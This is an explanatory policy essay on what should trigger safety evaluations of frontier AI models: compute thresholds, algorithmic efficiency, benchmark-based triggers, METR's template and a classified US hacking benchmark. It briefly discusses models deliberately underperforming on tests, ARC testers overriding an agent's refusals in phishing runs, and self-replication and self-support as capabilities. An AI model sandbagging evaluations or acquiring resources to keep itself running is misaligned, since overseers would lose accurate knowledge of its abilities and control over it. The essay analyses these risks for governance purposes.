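Only the European compute threshold is fully an evaluation trigger, because only the AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate every model above it. The American executive order required companies to share the results of any red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, but did not require them to do any. Heim and Koessler think the order still put strong pressure on companies to test, since a company with no results to share would look irresponsible. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. SB 53 requires large developers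 to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow the process they describe, but lets them choose the tests. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue under Article 52(2) that the model does not pose such a risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

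These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began a year later (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The American order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. GPT-3 used three times that much compute, though on ordinary text. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models need, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories. There is also less evidence that these tools improve predictably with more compute, and data quality matters more for them.

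### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure currently available for deciding which general-purpose models need further scrutiny, mainly because it is known before training starts. A training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so a developer has to calculate the compute in advance anyway. A regulator can then ask for good security before there is a model to steal. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after its release.

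Compute is also easy to calculate, and a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer that cuts compute while using the same algorithms ends up with a weaker model. Benchmark scores and parameter counts are easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it less useful, or remove many of its parameters after training without losing much ability.

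A compute threshold excludes most small developers because training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments, so a real project costs more. On the same assumptions, GPT-3's compute would have cost about $220,000 in 2024.

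In principle, an outsider can check how much compute a developer used, because a cloud company knows how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or code. In practice, the EU still depends on what developers declare, and those figures are open to dispute unless someone with access to the records checks them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. The letter came from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers.

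There is also no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler play this down because compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a frontier model will soon exceed the threshold under any counting method. Their argument is weaker for a developer who deliberately stops just below the threshold.

The more serious weakness is that compute is three steps away from risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. Each link is loose. Suppose the correlation at each step is 0.8, which is high, and that each quantity affects the next but has no other connection with the later ones. The correlation between compute and risk is then

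$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Those numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". It is still useful for separating a hobbyist's model from one that took a million times as much computing. It is much worse at ranking two models that are both within a factor of three of the line, and those are the cases a regulator and a company would argue about.

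### Above, at or below the frontier

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and described three places for a line.

A compute threshold can be set high enough that it covers only models larger than any that exist. These models are the most likely to surprise people, and there are few of them, so the rule is easy to administer. But it misses any danger already present in today's models. The US executive order set its threshold this way, at 10^26 operations, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it.

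Setting the threshold at the frontier also lets the regulator check companies' claims that their current models are safe. The EU did this with its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. At the time, one model available in Europe, Inflection's Inflection-2, had officially been reported as above the threshold, and outsiders estimated that GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and a few others were too.

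A threshold below the frontier, such as 10^24 FLOP, gives the largest margin of safety but also wastes the most effort. Heim and Koessler called this threshold very cautious for 2024, but thought it might become reasonable if society adapts too slowly to what models can do.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest that a regulator could lower the compute threshold for testing by about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. For example, if a regulator were concerned about models trained with 10^26 operations, testing would start at 10^25.

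A compute threshold can also change automatically. For example, the law could set it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model, which would keep it near the frontier. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the threshold would rise tenfold in about 20 months, and a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would no longer need testing. Better algorithms would probably make that new model more capable than today's largest. Exempting it is acceptable if evaluators have since tested even stronger models and found them safe. But if they found one dangerous, the rising threshold would exempt models that need attention. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to be able to override any automatic rule.

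### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

A fixed line covers less and less of what it was meant to cover, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of about five to fourteen. Eight months works out at slightly under a threefold gain each year. If the gain is exactly threefold, the compute needed to match GPT-4 after *t* years is

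$$C(t) = \frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{3^{t}}$$

| Years after GPT-4 | Compute needed to match it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Twice the EU line |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Below the EU line |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | About a fifth of the EU line |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^23 | A little over twice GPT-3's compute |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | Less than GPT-3 used |

At that rate, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 falls below the EU threshold in less than eight months. After four years, it is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 and costs about $175,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Even if efficiency only doubles each year, matching GPT-4 after four years takes 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the EU threshold.

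The calculation is limited because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and a small, efficient model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 may not match it at hacking or laboratory work. The average gain also may not apply equally to models of all sizes.

It matters little if new GPT-4-class models fall below the EU's compute threshold, since full tests of them would now be mostly wasted effort. The problem is a future model that is dangerous. Suppose the first such model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. That is above all four thresholds, and the AI Act would require its developer to test it. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, after about two years, and with less than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, after about four.

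Heim and Koessler treat a threefold reduction each year as the fastest rate at which regulators could need to lower the compute threshold. If defenders use AI to fix software faster than attackers can use it to break in, a given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous over time, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. A falling threshold would also cover more and more start-ups and university groups, which are least able to handle the paperwork. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma for the regulator, because better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

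Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Cheaper chips let more developers reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but they don't make a model trained with that many operations more capable. The Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that whoever wrote this confused wider access to computing with greater capability from the same amount of it.

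One remedy is to count effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, 2 × 10^25 FLOP used in 2026 is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Companies can use this measure to decide when to run their own tests. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now, because researchers do not agree on which ability to hold constant when measuring algorithmic gains, and a company would have to reveal its algorithmic advances to prove its figure.

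### Ability from outside the main training run

The formula above covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Stanford team used a version of this method to build its approximate copy of ChatGPT for under $600. Most of the computing went into the stronger model, so the small model's own total can be tiny. Under a preamble to the AI Act, the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data. That accounts for some of the missing computing, but a developer who buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing went into that model.

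Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to ignore computing used after pre-training. In 2024 it usually came to about 1% of the pre-training total and rarely to more than 14%, and measuring it for every later version of a model would have been burdensome. OpenAI's o1, released later that year, owed much of its skill at mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Other developers followed. The European Act counts this computing too, so its method suits these later models better. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the model is over the Act's threshold, but it would be under the threshold if only pre-training counted.

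Even a full count of training compute leaves out the computing done when people use the model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success, with no increase in training compute. Repeated attempts help an attacker only when a success is easy to recognise, as it usually is with a break-in.

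Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the stronger model on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more work into training a smaller model after the first stage, because that improved models faster than making them larger. If that estimate is right, a legal threshold set between the two compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

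Heim and Koessler had written that methods used after pre-training were unlikely to let a model overtake others pre-trained with far more compute. This one case doesn't refute them, because the gap in training compute between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may have been small and both figures are estimates. They had also said that pre-training might become less important, and expected any such change to be gradual. Epoch thought OpenAI would return to larger training runs for the next generation. Even so, the model with the largest training run is no longer reliably the most capable.

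### Whether a first filter is enough

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale well enough to justify a specific threshold. She concluded that compute thresholds as governments had set them were shortsighted and likely to fail.

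Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy, that it may become a worse one, and that thresholds need regular updating. But they argue that Hooker misunderstood what the thresholds are for and what the existing rules do. In their view, a compute threshold only identifies which models to examine, and the findings determine what the developer has to do about the risk. Environmental regulators similarly measure the concentration of a pollutant and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is above a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a large platform isn't necessarily harmful.

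The AI Act lets a developer present test results and ask for an exemption. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because a developer whose model is caught by mistake only has to do one evaluation and some paperwork.

Later testing can clear a harmless model that the compute filter caught, but it cannot find a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody tests that model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and say that other kinds of regulation partly deal with them. Efficient algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning all increase the number of such models. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest where only a compute threshold can trigger a test. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to make sure of catching the most capable models.

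### The dispute over the European number

The 10^25 threshold was a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, such as choosing job applicants. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the law, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the use of a single number as a significant departure from the Act's original approach, which did not depend on any particular technology.

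Legislators expected the compute threshold to go out of date. Article 51(3), in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning and a prominent voice on AI safety, was among the experts who also supported revising the threshold, along with adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Article 52(2) already lets developers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or quicker procedure.

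Epoch AI counted more than 30 models over the threshold by June 2025, compared with the handful that Heim and Koessler knew of a year before. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. Each one adds to the work of the Commission's AI Office, and most are probably weaker than models that evaluators have already examined.

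Critics also complain that the threshold misses models it should cover. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine it. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen this one. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, a developer in 2026 could stay just below the present threshold and build a model with about 40 times GPT-4's effective compute. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the American figure, the developer could reach about 400 times.

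The frontier has already passed those multiples. Its training compute grows fourfold each year and its efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. On that basis, 40 times GPT-4's effective compute corresponds to the best models of about early 2024, and 400 times to those of about early 2025. Developers and outside groups have tested stronger models than that. Raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2026 would therefore be defensible, provided that those tests found the stronger models safe and that the Commission reviewed the threshold within a year or so. Leaving the new threshold unchanged for another three years would be a mistake, because models just under it would keep improving. The burden on French and German companies is a reason to make the duties cheaper, but it is not evidence that a model is safe.

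The Commission has moved slowly on the compute threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The same note gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which increases reliance on the compute threshold. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

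The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error for 2025 rather than a sign that the Commission had revisited the subject. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) covered guidelines that the Commission issued on Friday, 18 July 2025, and the same date in 2026 was a Saturday.

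The AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the Act, met on 18 November 2026. Uuk's summary of the meeting includes a review of technological developments but no decision on the threshold. The Commission may be preparing a decision in private, but in late November, more than three months after it gained the power to fine developers, there was still no public sign that it had replaced the 10^25 threshold.

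## Measured capability as the trigger

A regulator who wants developers to safety-test every model as capable as GPT-4 could base the requirement on test scores instead of training compute (measured in FLOP), because scores measure what a model can do rather than what went into it. The regulator would still have to choose the tests, the threshold and the models to compare against, and those choices would determine which models the rule covers.

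### What "GPT-4-class" means as a score

The simplest measure is a single benchmark, but one score can badly misplace a model. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so any model with about that score would count as GPT-4-class. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers to adapt, lists an MMLU score of 85.7% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That score would make GPT-4o about as capable as the original GPT-4. On HumanEval, however, GPT-4o solved 91.0% of the programming problems, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4 in OpenAI's technical report.

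A composite index, such as Epoch's, draws on many benchmarks. A common way to build one is to give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and to assume that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Researchers then look for the values that best fit all the published scores. If *α* is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and another unit adds only 3 points. The benchmark is then close to saturated, so large improvements in ability barely change the score. An index can still separate strong models if researchers keep adding harder benchmarks. Even a plain average of MMLU and HumanEval scores puts GPT-4o about 12 points ahead of GPT-4.

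Benchmark saturation is less of a problem for a fixed trigger than for a ranking. If the trigger is 80% on MMLU, it doesn't matter that the best models all score around 90%, because they have all passed the trigger.

The effect of leaked benchmark questions depends on which model was trained on them. If a new model was trained on them, its score is too high and its developer may run an unnecessary full evaluation. Leaks into the reference model's training data make the threshold too high. For example, if leaked questions added five points to GPT-4's score, an equally capable new model that had not been trained on them would score five points lower and go untested. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems sorted by publication date, reduces this risk because testers can pick problems that appeared after a model's training data ended.

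General scores are also a poor guide to particular dangers. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, a skill that matters for biological weapons. GPT-4o scored 20%, about half the average human expert's 38.4%. Because the benchmarks measure different things, this result is compatible with GPT-4o being level with GPT-4 on MMLU and well ahead of it on the average of two benchmarks.

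Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3% on MMLU, higher than GPT-4o, but it scored lower on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (28.9% against 39.0%). The older Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in code.

The most useful definition of a GPT-4-class model is probably a model whose composite score falls within a stated band around GPT-4's. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's models gained 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 10 points a year. A band of five points either side would cover about a year of progress. The definition also has to specify the version of GPT-4, the prompts and the tools, since all three affect the score. A model inside the band can still be unusually good at one dangerous task, so evaluators also need tests for each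 hazard.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR wrote its template for companies whose models are well behind the best. They start with inexpensive benchmarks and treat a model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic harm is concerned, if three conditions hold:

1. The model is below a general capability threshold, which the developer sets conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
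2. The model is below a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on tests related to biology, hacking and AI research. These are substantially below the scores of early-2024 frontier models and human experts.
3. The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

A model that reaches the threshold on any one benchmark must undergo full evaluations. METR left the thresholds blank, with the scores of well-known models and human experts listed beside them, and gave early 2024 only as an example of a reference date. The table shows those scores with invented thresholds and an invented model.

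| Test | Task | METR's reference scores | Invented threshold | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic multiple-choice questions | o1 91.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% | 80% | 78% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, o1-mini 7.6% | 25% | 19% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% | 65% | 61% |
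| HumanEval | Short programs | GPT-4o 91.0% | 80% | 76% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% | 45% | 41% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% | 15% | 17% |
| eyeballvul | Finding security flaws in code | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% | 8% | 6% |
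| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | 35% | 30% |

The eyeballvul figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

The hypothetical model is weaker than GPT-4o on all six tests that have a GPT-4o score, and it had no special biological training. It stays below seven of the eight thresholds, but its 17% on BioLP-Bench exceeds the 15% threshold, so its developer has to start full evaluations. This is a sensible way to handle uneven ability, because low scores on the other tests can't offset a high score in biology.

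The model may have crossed the line by luck. If the developer used 200 questions, the standard error of a 17% score is about 2.7 points, so the model's true success rate could easily be below 15%. Using many tests makes such false alarms more common. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of exceeding each of eight thresholds by luck, and the chances were independent, its chance of exceeding at least one would be

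$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower. The developer can reduce the noise by adding questions, but should set the number of questions in advance, because rerunning the test until the model scores 14% would defeat the test's purpose.

### Full evaluations after a condition fails

When any condition fails, staff have to notify the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and stricter measures take effect at once. Evaluators look for tasks that a model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do, then try to show that their model can't do them. They have to try as hard as a malicious user with the model's files would, which can include training the model on harmful tasks. If they can't rule out an ability, the developer has to put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and release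 until it can.

METR would repeat the full evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. For example, if the last model evaluated took 5 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, the next full evaluation would be due at 2 × 10^25 FLOP or after six months, whichever came first. The six-month rule exists because people find better ways to use a model after its main training.

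### Weak points in the template

OpenAI's o1 came out in late 2024, so its scores don't show what the best models could do in early 2024. A developer who set the BioLP-Bench threshold just below o1's 33% would exempt models much better at the task than GPT-4o. The two OpenAI scores on ProtocolQA are based on the model's most common answer across 32 attempts, so a developer who gave its own model only one attempt would make it look weaker than it is. The biology scores for o1 and o1-preview come from versions with safety measures in place, and those versions may have refused some questions that the underlying model could have answered.

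A developer could also keep scores low on purpose, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform on its own. Faking low scores convincingly is harder on eight tests than on one. But at this early stage, METR requires thorough elicitation only if the developer includes agent benchmarks. Otherwise, methods such as having the model write out its reasoning are optional. Requiring some basic elicitation on every test would take little effort and make a low score more believable.

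No benchmark in the table directly tests self-replication or deception. METR leaves space for other hazards, and a developer building agents should use it. A small model trained intensively for long computer tasks might pass all eight tests and still be better than GPT-4 at acting alone.

Unlike compute, all these scores are known only after training. METR partly addresses this by asking developers to forecast, from their smaller models, how much compute a model would need to pass each threshold. Suppose a developer's models score 20% on LiveCodeBench at 10^24 FLOP and 28% at 4 × 10^24. If every fourfold increase in compute adds 8 points, the score will reach the hypothetical threshold of 35% at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. When planning a larger run, the developer would then know that it probably needs to prepare a full evaluation.

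An outside auditor would receive such forecasts every three to six months. The work of Lourie and colleagues suggests that these forecasts can easily be wrong, so a developer should also test partly trained versions rather than wait for the forecast date.

### Fixed and moving reference levels

The best models of early 2024 are a fixed reference level. A developer can update it under METR's template, but a committee must approve the change at least two weeks ahead, and the developer must publish it. A regulator could instead tie the trigger to the current best model, or to the best model that evaluators have found safe.

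GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, 41 points above GPT-4, which gives an idea of how far apart these choices have become. A hypothetical model built in September 2026 that scored 150, the same as GPT-5, would have been 24 points above GPT-4 and 17 below GPT-6 Astra.

| Trigger | Level in March 2023 | Level in September 2026 | Does the 150-point model need full tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score, fixed | 126 | 126 | Yes |
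| Ten points below the best current model | 116 | 157 | No |
| The best model that evaluators have found safe | Depends on what they have tested | Depends on what they have tested | Only if they have found no model at 150 or above safe |

A fixed capability level is predictable, and a model that exceeds it needs testing even if a competitor has built a stronger one. But more and more models exceed the level as the technology spreads, and fully evaluating them all would be mostly wasted effort.

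A trigger that moves with the frontier keeps the number of models to test manageable. But like a compute threshold that rises automatically, it goes up whether or not anyone has found the stronger models safe. In the example, the rule would exempt every model below 157. If danger begins at 145, a dangerous model that scores 150 would not get full tests, because a more capable one existed. Its developer might also have much weaker security than the company at the frontier. A saturated benchmark is also a problem, because a reference score already close to 100% can't keep rising with the frontier.

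Anderljung and colleagues discuss a rule that would cover only models more capable than those already shown to lack sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Barnes's 2023 position fits this rule. The threshold rises quickly when evaluators clear stronger models and stays the same when they find a dangerous one.

Anderljung and colleagues listed the rule as one option and did not recommend it over the others. They thought it would be difficult in practice to tell, before training, whether a new model will outperform one that has already been cleared. The cleared model may have used more compute and a larger dataset, while the new one uses a better algorithm or better data. To judge which difference matters, a regulator might need information that companies regard as highly sensitive.

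They also suggest a compute threshold that falls automatically as benchmark results show that algorithms have improved, much as some dollar amounts in American law change with inflation. Developers would know before training whether the threshold covered them, and the rule would still take some account of measured capability. It would work for typical improvements in efficiency but could miss a developer whose methods were far ahead of everyone else's.

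Of the three choices in the table, the known-safe level is the best guide to when full tests are worth running, provided that evaluators keep a separate level for each danger. For example, ARC's tests of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself couldn't show that an equally capable model was safe in biology. If better tools later make a cleared model much more capable, evaluators have to test it again or lower the known-safe level.

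### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a capability trigger too. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities, and it stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

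The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
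- results from benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use
- its effect on the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

If a developer used distillation to stay far below the compute threshold, the Commission could still designate the model. This flexibility is valuable, but the annex sets no required score, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies. Several of the criteria measure size or popularity instead of ability, though they may still be relevant because a flaw in a widely used model can affect more people.

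Anderljung and colleagues anticipated a problem with any rule of this sort. Someone has to assess a model's capabilities before deciding whether the rules apply to it. The solution is to make the first assessment easy. If the Commission published a short list of benchmarks and scores, as in METR's template, developers could run the tests themselves and the scientific panel could check doubtful cases.

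By late 2026 a GPT-4-class model was far from the most advanced, so a developer who used more than 10^25 FLOP to build one would have a good case for exemption, which is reasonable. But because the standard moves with the frontier, a developer could make the same argument about a model at a capability level that evaluators had found dangerous two years earlier. To keep that model under the rules, the Commission would have to rely on the model's impact or read "recorded" as including earlier models.

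### Executive Order 14409

The United States adopted a capability trigger in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, which the White House published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability. It also required them to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

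Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government select together. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days run only up to the release to trusted partners, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the scheme as sharing models before public release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or require developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations, so its threshold is more a trigger for government access than a strict evaluation trigger.

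Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* describes the order's apparent purpose as giving the government a head start to secure critical infrastructure before attackers get similar abilities. Measured hacking ability is a much better trigger for this than compute, since a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to attackers however much compute was used to train it. But the order would not cover a model that is excellent at biology and ordinary at hacking. Transformer expected biology to need a similar scheme soon.

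Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, both in the eight weeks after the signing. About 100 organisations had approved access, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Companies that depend on government goodwill may well see little practical difference between a request and a requirement.

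### The secret threshold

The order requires a classified benchmark without giving reasons, but there are good ones. A realistic test of attacks on power stations or military networks could show an enemy which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Secret questions are also much less likely to end up in training data. A developer who doesn't know the threshold can't adjust a model to score just below it.

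These are strong reasons to hide the test questions but weaker reasons to hide which abilities trigger a review. An attacker gains little from learning that the government reviews any model able to break into a well-defended server without help. Publishing an exact cutoff score is riskier, because some developers would aim just below it.

De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and proposes two levels. The government would publish a screening level, measured in computing power or capability, and keep its more demanding tests secret. Export controls have worked in a similar way for decades. Officials published the encryption key length or hardware performance that brought a product under the rules, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept their assessment methods classified.

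If the public screening level were well below the secret one, developers would gain little by aiming just under the public level, because they would have to make their models considerably weaker to avoid review. The government would have to examine more harmless models, but it could clear many of them quickly. The screen could include low-cost tests of a model's ability to find flaws in code, like the one in METR's template, and officials could replace these tests when they leaked or became too easy.

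De Mooy also wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues similarly wrote that a legal definition should make clear, before development begins, whether it covers a planned model. A capability score alone can't provide this advance notice, so the public screen would also need a compute figure or an agreed way to forecast scores from smaller models.

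The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. Outside assessors would help even if the threshold stayed secret, because they could check classified tests that the public can't see. Using them would add cost and time, which matters because the review is limited to 30 days.

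### What the public knew by December 2026

The administration finished the framework on schedule, which a White House official confirmed to CBS News in August without describing its contents. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the documents on 7 August and then went to court. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The nonprofit's lead lawyer told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

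In October the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) in a second set, claiming that every page was exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). For the framework itself, it cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

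The government's list of withheld records shows that the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models it covered or who had access to the text. By December the government had not published the required score or the kinds of hacking ability it measures, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold was near GPT-4's level or far above it, or whether it would move as models improved.

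## What counts as autonomous behaviour

Before it designates a model, the European Commission has to consider how autonomously the model works. Two officials could disagree about whether the same agent is autonomous, because people use the word in at least four ways. They may mean that an agent can finish a long job alone, is allowed to act without asking, does things nobody requested, or could keep itself running if its developer cut it off. An agent can be autonomous in one of these ways but not the others.

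### Four meanings of autonomy

*Unaided completion* means getting from the original instructions to the result without anyone adding information about how to do the task. It rules out only that kind of help because testers intervene for many reasons. In ARC's tests with twelve tasks, supervisors often overrode refusals, for example by replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. They did this ten times in one phishing run, about 6% of the agent's actions. The run can still count as unaided because these replacements don't help the agent work out the task, but a hint about what to try next would disqualify it.

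*Permission* is what the operator allows an agent to do without a person's approval. It is part of the set-up, and observers can check it by reading the settings and written rules. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains that a person approved every web-browsing action in the tests it describes but sometimes let several routine steps run in a row. Letting a weak model spend money without approval makes it more autonomous in this sense but no more capable.

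An *unrequested action* falls outside the task and the permissions, and no person in charge suggested it. Ordinary intermediate steps don't count. If someone asks an agent to book a flight, visiting an airline's website is an ordinary step, but also booking a hotel would be an unrequested action. Observers need the limits of the task in writing before the run, or they will argue about what the operator meant.

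*Self-support* is the ability to get money and computing power, keep running and make working copies without human help.

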